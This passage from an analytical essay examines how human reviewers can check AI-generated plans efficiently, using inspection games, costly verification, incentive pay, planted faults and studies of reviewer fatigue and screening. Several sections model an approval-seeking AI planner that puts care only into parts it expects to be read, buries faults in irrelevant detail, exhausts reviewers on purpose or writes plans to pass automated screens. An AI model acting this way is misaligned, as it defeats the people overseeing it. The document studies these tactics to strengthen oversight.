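Without that knowledge, a summary can do harm even when every plan is either sound or faulty. The "low risk" label from before applied to 60% of plans. Suppose the reviewer believes that only 0.1% of labelled plans are faulty, when the true figure is 3%. Since 5% of all plans are faulty, the true rate among unlabelled plans is 8%, but the reviewer assumes it is 12.4%. The reviewer therefore approves the labelled plans unread and reads the others a little too suspiciously. Decision quality falls from 8.45 without the label to 7.04 with it. A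 reviewer who knew both true rates would have read plans from both groups, and decision quality would have stayed at 8.45.

The label worsens the verdict here because the reviewer trusts it enough to stop reading. A team could check whether that trust is justified by closely examining a sample of labelled plans. About 100 plans without a fault would rule out a fault rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

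## Incentives of the planner and of the reviewer

The calculations so far assume that faults occur by chance and that the reviewer bears the loss from a bad verdict. But a planner may gain from approval regardless of how good its plan is, for example if its training rewarded accepted plans or if customers pay its supplier for each accepted plan. A salaried reviewer may lose very little when an approved plan goes wrong. Economists know both problems well from tax audits, loans and employment contracts.

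### Reading at random

Suppose a plan has five equally important parts, the reviewer has time to read one, and careful work takes the planner some effort. If the reviewer always reads the first part, a planner that cares only about approval has a reason to work carefully on that part but not on the other four. The reviewer will keep finding sound work and may conclude that the planner is reliable.

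Suppose the planner gains 1 from being careless in a part that nobody reads and loses 4 if the reviewer finds the fault. If the reviewer reads the part with probability r, carelessness is worth (1 − r) − 4r, or 1 − 5r, on average. This is zero when r is 20%, the chance that a given part is read if the reviewer picks one of the five at random. Reading one random part therefore removes the gain from carelessness in the whole plan, while reading one the planner can predict removes it only in that part. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment with market vendors, found that predictable inspections worked less well than unpredictable ones.

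Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. In the version below, a sound plan gains the reviewer 10 and a faulty one loses 90, as before. Reading the plan lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1.8 and reveals any fault. Each cell gives the reviewer's payoff and then the planner's.

| | Planner takes care | Planner is careless |
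|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads first | 8.2, 0 | −1.8, −4 |
| Reviewer approves unread | 10, 0 | −90, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the planner always took care, the reviewer would stop reading, but then the planner would become careless and the reviewer would have to start reading again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. The reviewer reads 20% of plans, for the reason above. The planner is careless in 2% of all plans, because reading then saves 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 on average, which equals the cost of reading.

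Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the planner's penalty for a discovered fault cuts the reviewer's reading rate to 11% but leaves the planner's carelessness at 2%. Halving the effort of reading lowers carelessness to 1% and does not change the reading rate.

The reviewer can raise their expected payoff from 8, its equilibrium value, to about 9.6 by announcing a reading rate just above 20% and keeping to it. Carelessness then becomes unprofitable for the planner, so every plan is sound. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. Keeping to the announced rate is hard because, when every plan is sound, each reading looks like a waste of time. Letting software pick which plans to read may help the reviewer keep to it.

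Von Stengel's work also covers a limited number of inspections spread over time, when the other side can see them happen. Suppose the reviewer can read only one of the next five plans, and the planner loses as much by being caught as it gains from an undetected fault. The reviewer does best to read the first plan with probability 1/6, then the next three with probabilities 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 if it has not yet read one. It always reads the last plan if it has read none of the others. The reviewer can follow this rule without knowing whether the earlier unread plans were faulty. But once the reviewer has used its one reading, the planner has no more reason to take care. Drawing lots separately for each plan avoids this, but the workload then varies.

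Random reading protects against a planner that responds to the reviewer, but it wastes time if the planner only makes honest mistakes. In the earlier three-part plan, always reading part A, the database change, improved on approving unread by 3.65, while reading one of the three parts at random would improve on it by at most 1.5. A reviewer can combine the two approaches by always reading A and sometimes reading B as well. Once A has proved sound, reading B gives a net loss of 0.2, so reading it one time in five loses only about 0.04 per plan. Without some such rule, the reviewer may never read the parts that take the most effort. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), which combines random inspections with payments, contains a similar result: the agents who are most costly to inspect may escape monitoring.

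### Checking the decisive claims

A planner also makes claims about its plan, and the reviewer can check those claims with some effort. Robert Townsend introduced this problem into economics in 1979. In the contracts he studied, one side privately observes how a project turned out, and the other can pay to verify it. The simplest case is a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender examines the accounts only if the borrower says it can't pay. A borrower gains nothing by falsely saying it can pay, so the lender doesn't need to check that claim.

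Townsend's contracts rely on payments, which Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) rule out in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*. They study a choice between a new policy and the status quo, which is much like approving or rejecting a plan. Each agent knows something about the policy's value and is for or against it. An agent can either vote, which carries a default weight, or make a specific claim, which the decision-maker discounts by the cost of checking it. The policy goes ahead if the total is positive. In the best procedure, the decision-maker checks every decisive claim and no others, where a claim is decisive if the outcome would have been different had the agent only voted. An agent caught lying gets the outcome it didn't want.

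Suppose a planner claims that its plan is worth 10, and checking this costs 2, so the claim counts for 8. An AI critic that opposes the plan claims a harm of 5, which costs 1 to check, so its claim counts for −4. The total is 4, which favours approval. A vote without a claim counts for 3 in favour or −2 against. If the planner had only voted, the total would have been −1, so its claim is decisive and the reviewer checks it. If the critic had only voted, the total would have been 6 and the plan would still have passed, so its claim needs no check. If the critic exaggerated enough to change the verdict, its claim would become decisive and the reviewer would check it.

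If votes without supporting evidence get some weight, agents with a weak case have less to gain from lying, so the decision-maker can check less often. Erlanson and Kleiner apply their results to the European Commission's merger reviews. The Commission might credit every merger with a standard efficiency gain, without documentation, and discount claims that are hard to verify. It should also work out which claims are decisive before checking any.

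Like random inspection, this procedure requires commitment. If it works, nobody lies and every check confirms the claim, so a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip the checks. The procedure also assumes that the agents know whether their claims are true. The threat of a check won't prevent a planner's honest mistakes, although a check can still catch them.

A planner may also suggest what to check. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller who always wants a sale and a buyer who can inspect only one attribute of the product. Suppose there are two attributes, each good half the time. If the seller points to the better one, the buyer finds it good 75% of the time instead of 50%, but when it is good, the chance that the other is also good is one in three instead of one in two. A buyer who understands this can still follow the advice if a product with one good attribute is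 worth buying. If a single bad attribute would make the purchase a mistake, the buyer should inspect the attribute the seller did not recommend, and the seller then gains nothing from a recommendation. Many plans resemble this second case, because one serious fault can ruin them.

Choosing a check at random can reveal much more than the check covers. In an example from *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a job candidate knows his maths and coding scores and wants to seem as strong as possible overall, but the firm can test only one skill. The firm asks what share of his total comes from maths and gives the maths test with that probability. A candidate with 60 in maths and 20 in coding should report 75%, which lets the firm work out either score from the other. If he reports 50%, the firm infers a total of 120 from the maths test or 40 from the coding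 test. These average to the true total of 80, so he gains nothing by lying. If the firm had fixed the test in advance, it would have learned only one score. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is impossible when strengths reinforce each other in the candidate's payoff, which is probably the case for a plan that needs every part to work.

### Deliberate overload

A planner that only wants approval may have a reason to add detail, whereas an adviser who shares the reviewer's goals may leave detail out to direct attention to what matters. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models an expert who gains if a customer buys and who must disclose everything relevant. The expert never lies, but the customer can study only a few topics. If the customer would buy by default, learning more can only make a sale less likely, so the expert surrounds the relevant topic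 with irrelevant ones. Persson cites a Pew Health Group analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks, which found that their disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages.

In the three-part plan, reading A was worth 4.65 and cost 1. Suppose the plan also has 19 inconsequential sections, each of which costs 1 to read. The reviewer can't tell them from A and has time to read only two sections. The chance of reading A is then 10%, so reading two sections is worth about 0.47 and costs 2. The reviewer's best choice is to approve the plan without reading it, even though the plan discloses everything.

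In Persson's model, overload gets worse as topics become easier to add, and an AI planner can add text with almost no effort. Requiring the planner to present the main risks first, in a fixed format, would help. But Persson shows that the expert can respond by making the product itself more complicated. For example, a landlord can split the rent into separate charges for maintenance, parking and laundry, so that a tenant who looks into one or two of them learns little about the total. A rule for AI plans would therefore have to limit the plan itself as well as its description, perhaps by capping how much change a single plan can propose.

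The expert's incentive reverses if the customer would refuse by default. The expert then has to persuade the customer by simplifying the product and explaining it well. This supports Drexler's advice to treat poorly explained plans as candidates for rejection. Rejecting everything by default would be wasteful when 95% of plans are sound, but a reviewer who reliably sends back unclear plans gives the planner much the same reason to be clear.

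### Paying a reviewer to stay alert

A reviewer who bears only part of the consequences behaves like one with a higher attention cost λ. If λ is 20 and the reviewer bears 40% of the gains and losses, they act as if λ were 50. At a fault rate of 5%, this reviewer approves 63% of faulty plans instead of 8%, and one who bears only 10% of the gains and losses approves every plan without reading it.

An employer could pay reviewers for correct verdicts, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

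In a simple case of the model, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of catching a fault if there is one. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The employer can't observe the effort and pays R for each correct verdict. If a share p of plans is faulty, effort raises the chance of a correct verdict by pe, so the reviewer chooses e = pR. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to pay 0.8/p per correct verdict.

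| Fault rate | Payment per correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 |

This effort costs the reviewer 0.32 per plan. At a fault rate of 1%, it prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 90 = 0.72, so it is worth making. But the employer would have to pay about 80 per plan to induce this effort, and nearly all of that would reward verdicts that would have been correct anyway.

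Yin and colleagues prove that payments proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Paying only for a random sample of verdicts doesn't help, because nearly all the plans in the sample are sound too. More complex schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect record, might cost less. But even for a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the payment must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), so it still grows without limit as the planner improves.

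These results assume that pay can't be negative. A fine of 80 for each missed fault would create the same incentive and cost a reviewer with an effort of 0.8 only 0.16 per plan on average. Few people would accept a job on those terms, particularly if some faults are impossible to find.

According to Wharton, firms may respond to the paradox by delaying better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer who wants a person to put in effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

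Wharton suggests, among other remedies, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the fault rate is 1% overall, but all the faults are in a recognisable tenth of the plans. The fault rate in that tenth is 10%, so the payment per correct verdict drops from 80 to 8, and the employer pays it for only a tenth of the plans. The average cost per plan falls a hundredfold, to about 0.8. Wharton also recommends building jobs around deciding when to trust the AI, rather than asking people to check everything.

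### Choosing whether to verify at all

People who work with AI often decide for themselves how much to hand over. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's main illustration, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution.

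With these numbers, a worker who is poor at finding errors doesn't check at all. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 1.4. The worker therefore does the task by hand if the effort is worth 1.3, but delegates it if the effort is worth 1.5. This small increase in effort lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. A worker who is good at finding errors also delegates, but checks the result and can succeed about 80% of the time.

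In this model, the institution has more to lose from a failure than the worker does, but nobody is biased or mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can lead some workers to delegate too much, and that changing their incentives doesn't always improve results.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) adds workers' mistaken beliefs about the AI. If workers judge the AI accurately, a larger AI improves joint performance. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a larger AI makes the results worse. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs or charging them part of the cost of using the AI. The correction is most useful when workers overrate the AI. When they underrate it, the firm may benefit from their extra effort, so correcting them can lower its profit.

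Other remedies are meant to make attention easier rather than reward it more. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important points.

### Planted faults

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer, with probability ρ, replace the AI's output with one that contains a known error, and pay a bonus b if the reviewer catches it. In the simple case above, the reviewer chooses e = ρb, which doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. If 4% of plans contain a planted error, a bonus of 20 produces an effort of 0.8. The employer pays 0.04 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.64 per plan instead of about 80, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors.

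Rational inattention leads to a similar conclusion. At a real fault rate of 1% and λ = 20, the reviewer approves about 43% of faulty plans. Suppose another 4% of plans contain planted faults that look just like real ones and carry the same penalty. The reviewer then reads as if the fault rate were 5%, and approves only about 8% of the plans with real faults.

| Per 1,000 plans | Without planted faults | With 40 planted faults |
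|---|---|---|
| Real faults approved | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Sound plans rejected | 9 | 70 |
| Attention cost per plan | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The extra suspicion makes the verdicts worse overall, because stopping 3.6 more real faults adds 320 in value, while rejecting about 62 more sound plans loses 620. Net value had to fall, because a reviewer who bears all the consequences was already reading as closely as the plans deserved. Planting faults makes more sense if a faulty plan does much more harm to other people than to the reviewer. If the reviewer's own payoffs stay the same, the total harm from a real fault, including harm to the reviewer, would have to exceed about 175 for the verdicts to improve, and about 600 to justify the extra attention as well.

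A second look at the rejected plans could recover some of the loss. The team knows which faults it planted and can set those plans aside, which leaves about 80 rejected plans per 1,000. Only 12% of these are faulty, barely above the break-even rate of 10%, so a second reader could approve many of the 70 sound ones.

Planted faults also let the team estimate the share of faults a reviewer misses, which is otherwise hard to learn. The estimate is rough unless the team plants many. If the reviewer misses 3 out of 40, the estimated miss rate is 7.5%, but the true rate could easily be from 2% to 20%.

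The method works only if planted faults resemble real ones, because reviewers who can tell them apart can earn the bonus without looking any harder for real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may look unnatural. Past mistakes are genuine, but they are limited in number, and a newer planner may make different ones.

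A bonus for catching faults also rewards a reviewer who rejects everything, so the team has to penalize wrongful rejections or require the reviewer to identify the fault. It must also prevent the plans with planted faults from being carried out, since the reviewer in the example would approve about 3 of the 40.

In tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' method reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by 70% to 80%. The workers in these tests were simulated and chose their effort using the model's formula, so the savings depend on real people responding to bonuses in the same way. Yin and colleagues urge employers to pay fairly and be open about the monitoring. Disclosing how often faults are planted shouldn't weaken the method, because the reviewer in their model already knows the rate.

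## Simulations and data tests of rules for spending review time

In the earlier worked examples, the reviewer knew the fault rates and the losses. A team using a rule for spending review time has to estimate them, and its estimates may be poor. Researchers have tested such rules on recorded decisions and simulated reviewers. Most of this work is about medical images, scientific papers or single agent actions, so it applies only partly to whole plans.

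### Choosing X-rays for a radiologist

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that knowledge the AI system lacks is useful only if it changes the decision, although teams often justify human review by showing that the person has such knowledge. They define "boundary regret" as the loss from keeping the AI system's decision after hearing the person's opinion. Averaged over the opinions the person might give, boundary regret equals the value of information.

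The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read for five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. An image classifier gave the probability of each condition, and a statistical model estimated how much a radiologist's opinion should change that probability. They treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. They then varied the break-even probability, above which it is better to treat the patient as having the condition.

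When the break-even probability was 50%, the opinions that improved the prediction most also tended to be the most valuable, with an average correlation of 0.48. At 17%, the correlation disappeared. At 83%, only 7 of the 25 pairs included any X-ray on which the radiologist's opinion could change the decision. Even among the tenth of X-rays where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the opinion was worth nothing for 97%. This was because the classifier rarely gave a probability near 83%, not because the radiologists knew less.

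The next test was to choose a limited number of X-rays for a radiologist to read. The table shows how much each rule raised the total payoff per 1,000 X-rays when the radiologist read 100 of them. A correct decision is worth 1, except when the break-even probability is 17% or 83%, where a correct decision on the higher-stakes type of case is worth 5.

| Rule for choosing X-rays | Break-even at 50% | Break-even at 17% | Break-even at 83% |
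|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 88 | 100 | 3 |
| Closest to the break-even probability | 74 | 97 | 3 |
| Classifier most uncertain (entropy) | 74 | 77 | 0 |
| Opinion most informative | 46 | 61 | 0 |
| Referral rule learned from past cases | 29 | 95 | 1 |
| Random | 39 | 53 | 1 |

Choosing the X-rays closest to the break-even probability worked nearly as well as the full calculation, though it uses no information about the radiologist. When the break-even probability is 50%, this rule is the same as choosing the most uncertain cases, but at 17%, choosing the most uncertain cases gained a fifth less. A reviewer of AI plans with a break-even fault rate of 10% should therefore look first at plans whose estimated fault rate is around 10%. Plans around 50% are better rejected or sent back, unless reading them could justify approval.

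This only works if the estimates are reasonably accurate. In a separate simulation, Shah and colleagues distorted the probabilities by an amount that would turn 10% into 23%. Some distortions led the rule to assign a positive value to between 23% and 51% of the opinions that were actually worthless, while others did no harm in this respect. The X-ray results also depend on someone making the best use of each opinion. A statistical model did this in the test, but a real team might ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

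### Three aspects out of ten

A reviewer also has to choose which parts of a single document to review. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as the rigour of the claims, originality, clarity and ethics. A language model scored every aspect of each paper, and a rule then chose a few aspects for a person to judge. They aimed to predict the average score each paper's reviewers gave it.

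Their rule gives priority to aspects that affect the final score and that the AI system judges poorly. For a single aspect, the priority is

(effect on the final score)² × (variance in human judgment that the AI scores don't explain)

An AI system that marks every paper two points too high causes no problem, because a constant bias is easy to correct, but one that gives nearly every paper the same mark explains none of the variance.

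Suppose the earlier three-part plan has no AI assessment and its payoff replaces the final score. A fault in A lowers the payoff by 100 and has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, so A's priority is 100² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475. B gets 64 and C gets 1. This is the same order as ranking by value of information, but C gets a little priority even though reading it could not change the verdict. This happens because the rule is designed for predicting a score, so it gives weight to precision even where the reviewer doesn't need it.

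When asked directly for a score from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.87 points on average. It recommended accepting 96% of the papers the conference had rejected. A regression on its ten aspect scores reduced the average error to about 0.70. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced it to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten.

The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the rigour of the claims, originality and significance. Choosing aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger. Choosing those where the AI system and the human were most likely to disagree did 0.08 to 0.14 points worse when the person judged two aspects. A version that chose different aspects for different papers did slightly worse than the fixed list. This is encouraging for teams that review many similar plans, since a fixed list of parts to read requires no calculation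 during the review.

The rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews discussed it and the data contained almost no variation to learn from. Rare faults in plans would cause a similar problem. If one plan in 1,000 has a particular fault, a record of 500 plans has a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and a rule fitted to such a record would give the fault no priority. Tan and colleagues recommend a list of protected aspects that a person always judges. Protecting ethics added one question per paper and otherwise hardly changed accuracy.

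No reviewer took part in the study. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews. The same reviews supplied the scores that the rule had to predict, so the results are probably optimistic. When the judgments came from one reviewer and the score from the others, judging two aspects still gave 86% to 94% of the possible improvement. The researchers don't claim that the rule saves time, because a person may have to read most of a paper to judge even one aspect of it. A reviewer may also have to read most of a plan to judge one aspect of it if the plan's parts depend on each other.

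### What a signal adds to existing decisions

Before giving reviewers a new automated check, a team needs to know whether it would add information they don't already use. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from records of past decisions. It defines a signal's "agent-complementary information value" as the best payoff achievable using both the decisions and the signal, minus the best payoff achievable using the decisions alone.

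Suppose a team has records of 1,000 plans, with the usual gain of 10 and loss of 90, and runs the new check on all of them afterwards.

| Reviewer's verdict | Check raises a flag | Plans | Faulty plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | No | 840 | 10 |
| Approved | Yes | 40 | 10 |
| Rejected | No | 70 | 14 |
| Rejected | Yes | 50 | 16 |

The reviewer's verdicts alone give an average payoff of 6.8 per plan. Of the approved plans with a flag, 25% are faulty, which is above the break-even rate, so the team should have rejected them. The other verdicts are still right once the flag is known. Overruling these 40 approvals raises the payoff to 7.4, so the check adds 0.6 per plan. Without a reviewer, the check would add 1.7, raising the payoff from 5 to 6.7. The reviewer's verdicts therefore already reflect most of what the check can find.

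Real signals are seldom this simple, so Guo and colleagues train two prediction models on the records. One predicts the outcome from the decisions alone and the other from the decisions and the signal. For each case, they find the best action according to each model and compare the actual payoffs of those actions. The team has to know the outcomes, including for a sample of rejected plans, and should test the models on cases they weren't trained on.

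The method assumes that any information people use shows up in their decisions. This is doubtful when the only record is "approve" or "reject". A reviewer whose estimate of the fault rate rises from 2% to 8% because of a warning will still approve the plan, so the warning looks unused. Recording that estimate as well would better show what information the reviewer used.

In an experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess house prices and then revise their guesses after seeing an AI prediction. The researchers disguised two features of the houses so that people couldn't interpret them. The two AI models were about equally accurate, but only one used these features. According to the method, that model had more to add to people's own guesses. It reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. The difference was larger, 6.9 points against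 5.3, when the screen also highlighted the features that gave the AI prediction its extra value. So supplying new information may not be enough unless reviewers can see which part is new to them.

Guo and colleagues also analysed earlier data on people trying to spot fake videos. The AI predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. Judgments by people who had seen the predictions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

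### Reviewers who tire

These rules treat each review as separate, but a reviewer who reads many plans in a row may get worse at it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package, deploying software or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model scored the risk of each action, and a simulated guard referred actions above a threshold score to a reviewer and allowed the rest.

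The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, the chance is 50% at the 75th review and 20% from the 90th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
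|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything is worse because safe actions tire the reviewer. Each extra safe action early in the queue moves every later action back one place. If the queue is long enough for reliability to fall from 100% to 20%, this lowers the reviewer's reliability on the later actions by a total of 0.8. Since two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, each early safe action lets about 0.53 more dangerous ones through.

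Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and points out that the result follows directly from that assumption. If the reviewer's reliability fell only to 80%, referring a safe action early would let through 0.13 more dangerous actions instead of 0.53. If reliability never fell, referring everything would be best. A team can't use these figures to decide what share of its agents' actions to refer, but they do show that it should find out how quickly its own reviewers tire before it adds more approvals.

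The order of the queue also matters. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would do no harm in this model, because it would not affect the earlier reviews. When each action needs its own approval, the reviewer usually has to take the actions as they come up. The parts of a plan are all available at once, so the riskiest can go at the top, where the reviewer reaches them before getting tired.

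An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In another simulation, with a capacity of 25, Turan placed one malicious action after a series of harmless ones. A cautious guard that referred 88% of harmless actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that referred only 26% of them stopped the attack when fewer than about 100 harmless actions came first, but with 250 it did no better than the cautious guard.

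The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real reviewers also make mistakes even when they aren't tired, so more dangerous actions would probably get through than in the simulation.

### Reviewers with a queue

A reviewer who never tires may still read less closely when there is more to read. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), *Queue & AI*, tasks arrive at random and wait for a team that has limited time. Every minute spent checking one AI draft delays all the tasks behind it. The team first glances at each draft and estimates the probability p that it contains an error. It then checks the draft only if p is above a threshold:

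threshold = c / (κL)

Here c is the cost of the delay caused by one more unit of checking time, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and κ is the rate at which checking removes risk. If p is above the threshold, the best checking time is

(1/κ) ln(p / threshold)

This amount of checking leaves every checked draft with a remaining risk exactly at the threshold, whatever its initial risk. The rationally inattentive reviewer described earlier similarly always stops at the same belief. In the queueing model, however, the stopping point depends on how busy the team is.

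Bartolucci and Vivo give an example where κ and L are both 2. When most drafts have an intermediate risk, the delay penalty is 0.43 per unit of checking time and the threshold is 10.6%. When risky drafts become more common, the team has more to check, the queue gets longer, and the delay penalty rises to 1.32. This raises the threshold to 33%, so the team checks each draft less carefully even though more of them are risky. A draft with a 50% chance of error gets 0.21 units of checking instead of 0.77, and drafts with a risk of 20% or 30% no longer get any.

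This happens without fatigue, carelessness or mistaken beliefs, so telling reviewers to be more careful would not address the cause. Hiring more reviewers, sending them fewer plans or making the plans easier to check would address it. The model is purely theoretical, though, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers for illustration. Real reviewers may not know how long the queue is or care about the people waiting in it.

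They also show why the average time per task is a poor measure of whether AI assistance helps. For a one-person team that receives a tasks per hour, each of which takes a random time T, the average wait before work on a task begins is

a E[T²] / (2(1 − a E[T]))

Because the time is squared, a few very long tasks can outweigh many short ones. In one example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average and varies little. With AI assistance, checking the draft usually takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases a missed error causes a lot of extra work later, which raises the average to 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI assistance shortens the wait only if more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, when the team is so busy that the lower average matters more than the occasional long task. A team that times only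 its reviews of plans will miss the hours spent repairing faulty ones.

### The limits of cheap screening

One response to a shortage of reading time is to have software screen everything and pass the most suspicious parts to a person. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much this can achieve. Suppose software screens N parts and a person reads B of them, and that a share p of all parts have a fault. The share of faulty parts among those the person reads can be at most

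p + √(0.35 × J × N/B)

where J is the number of bits that the screening score reveals, on average, about whether a part is faulty.

If 2% of parts are faulty and the reviewer reads 50 out of 1,000 at random, on average 2% of what they read will be faulty. A weak screen that reveals 0.001 bits per part could raise this to at most 10.3%. Screening four times as many parts only doubles the maximum improvement, because it grows with the square root of the number of parts screened.

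Most screens will fall well short of the limit. The person reads only the parts with the highest scores, so the result depends on how often the screen produces extreme scores. If the evidence from the screen follows a bell curve, about 3.4% of the parts the person reads will be faulty, compared with a limit of 10.3%. Screening 100,000 parts instead of 1,000 would raise the limit to 85%, but the actual share only to about 5%. You shows that the benefit of screening more parts grows much faster if the scores have a heavy tail, with a few far higher than the rest.

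For plan review, this favours checks that rarely flag anything but are nearly certain when they do, such as a search for commands that delete a database. A general "risk score" that varies smoothly from part to part is less useful for picking out a handful of parts to read. But the analysis by You leaves out deception, and a planner that knows how the screen works might write plans that score well. The analysis also measures success by how much uncertainty falls and ignores how much harm a fault would do.

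### When an agent should ask

An agent can also save the reviewer's time by asking about the one detail that matters instead of leaving the reviewer to find it in a plan. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that ask a question only if its expected benefit exceeds a fixed penalty per question. A language model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, generates possible answers to each candidate question and estimates how much they would improve the final choice.

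The researchers compared this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the agent's confidence reached a set level. In one test, the agent earned a reward of 1 for identifying an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alternative in each row is the best of those they tried, chosen after seeing the results.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | Its result |
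|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | Ask five questions | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | Ask nothing | 0 |

The value-of-information rule did best at the three lower costs without any tuning, and it led to more questions about diseases, where the stakes were higher, than about animals. The best confidence level or number of questions changed with the cost, so a team would have to retune it for each task.

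At the two highest costs, the rule lost. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The negative result at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

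A later study, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. It rated the attention each question demanded at 1 to 3 units, depending on how hard the question was to read and whether the agent could have done without it. Two people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which was more tiring. Their judgments agreed with this measure 75% of the time. All the figures below are on scales from 0 to 100.

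| Rule | Task reward | Attention cost | Judged value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Budget of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| The same budget, with a check of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The value-of-information rule didn't reduce the attention cost, while a fixed budget more than halved it. But the rule in this study estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the outcome. This is closer to measuring entropy, which can favour questions that are informative but irrelevant to the decision. The tasks were also more open-ended than those of Dong and colleagues, who gave their agents a fixed set of possible questions and actions. So the two studies don't really contradict each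 other, though this one shows how easily the method can go wrong in practice.

Budgets also reduce reward. With a limit of one question, agents kept 86% of their total reward, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. They kept only 49% of the reward that came from asking, compared with 80% when the limit was three. In a separate test on research tasks, where users held back many more details, budgets reduced the burden on users' attention by only 16%, and the loss of reward cancelled out the benefit.

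In the last row of the table, the agent checks each question against a record of what the user has already said. This check removed 20% of the questions judged to have low value but only 5% of those judged to have high value. When Zhang and colleagues took away the record, the check removed high-value and low-value questions alike. A planner could run the same check, with the record, before it asks a reviewer to confirm something. A hard limit on questions would protect the reviewer if the planner's estimates are wrong.

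### Several agents and one person

A person who oversees several agents has to decide whose question to answer first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can each search for a missing detail, ask the person or carry on with other work. They prove that no score calculated for each task separately can always put the questions in the best order.
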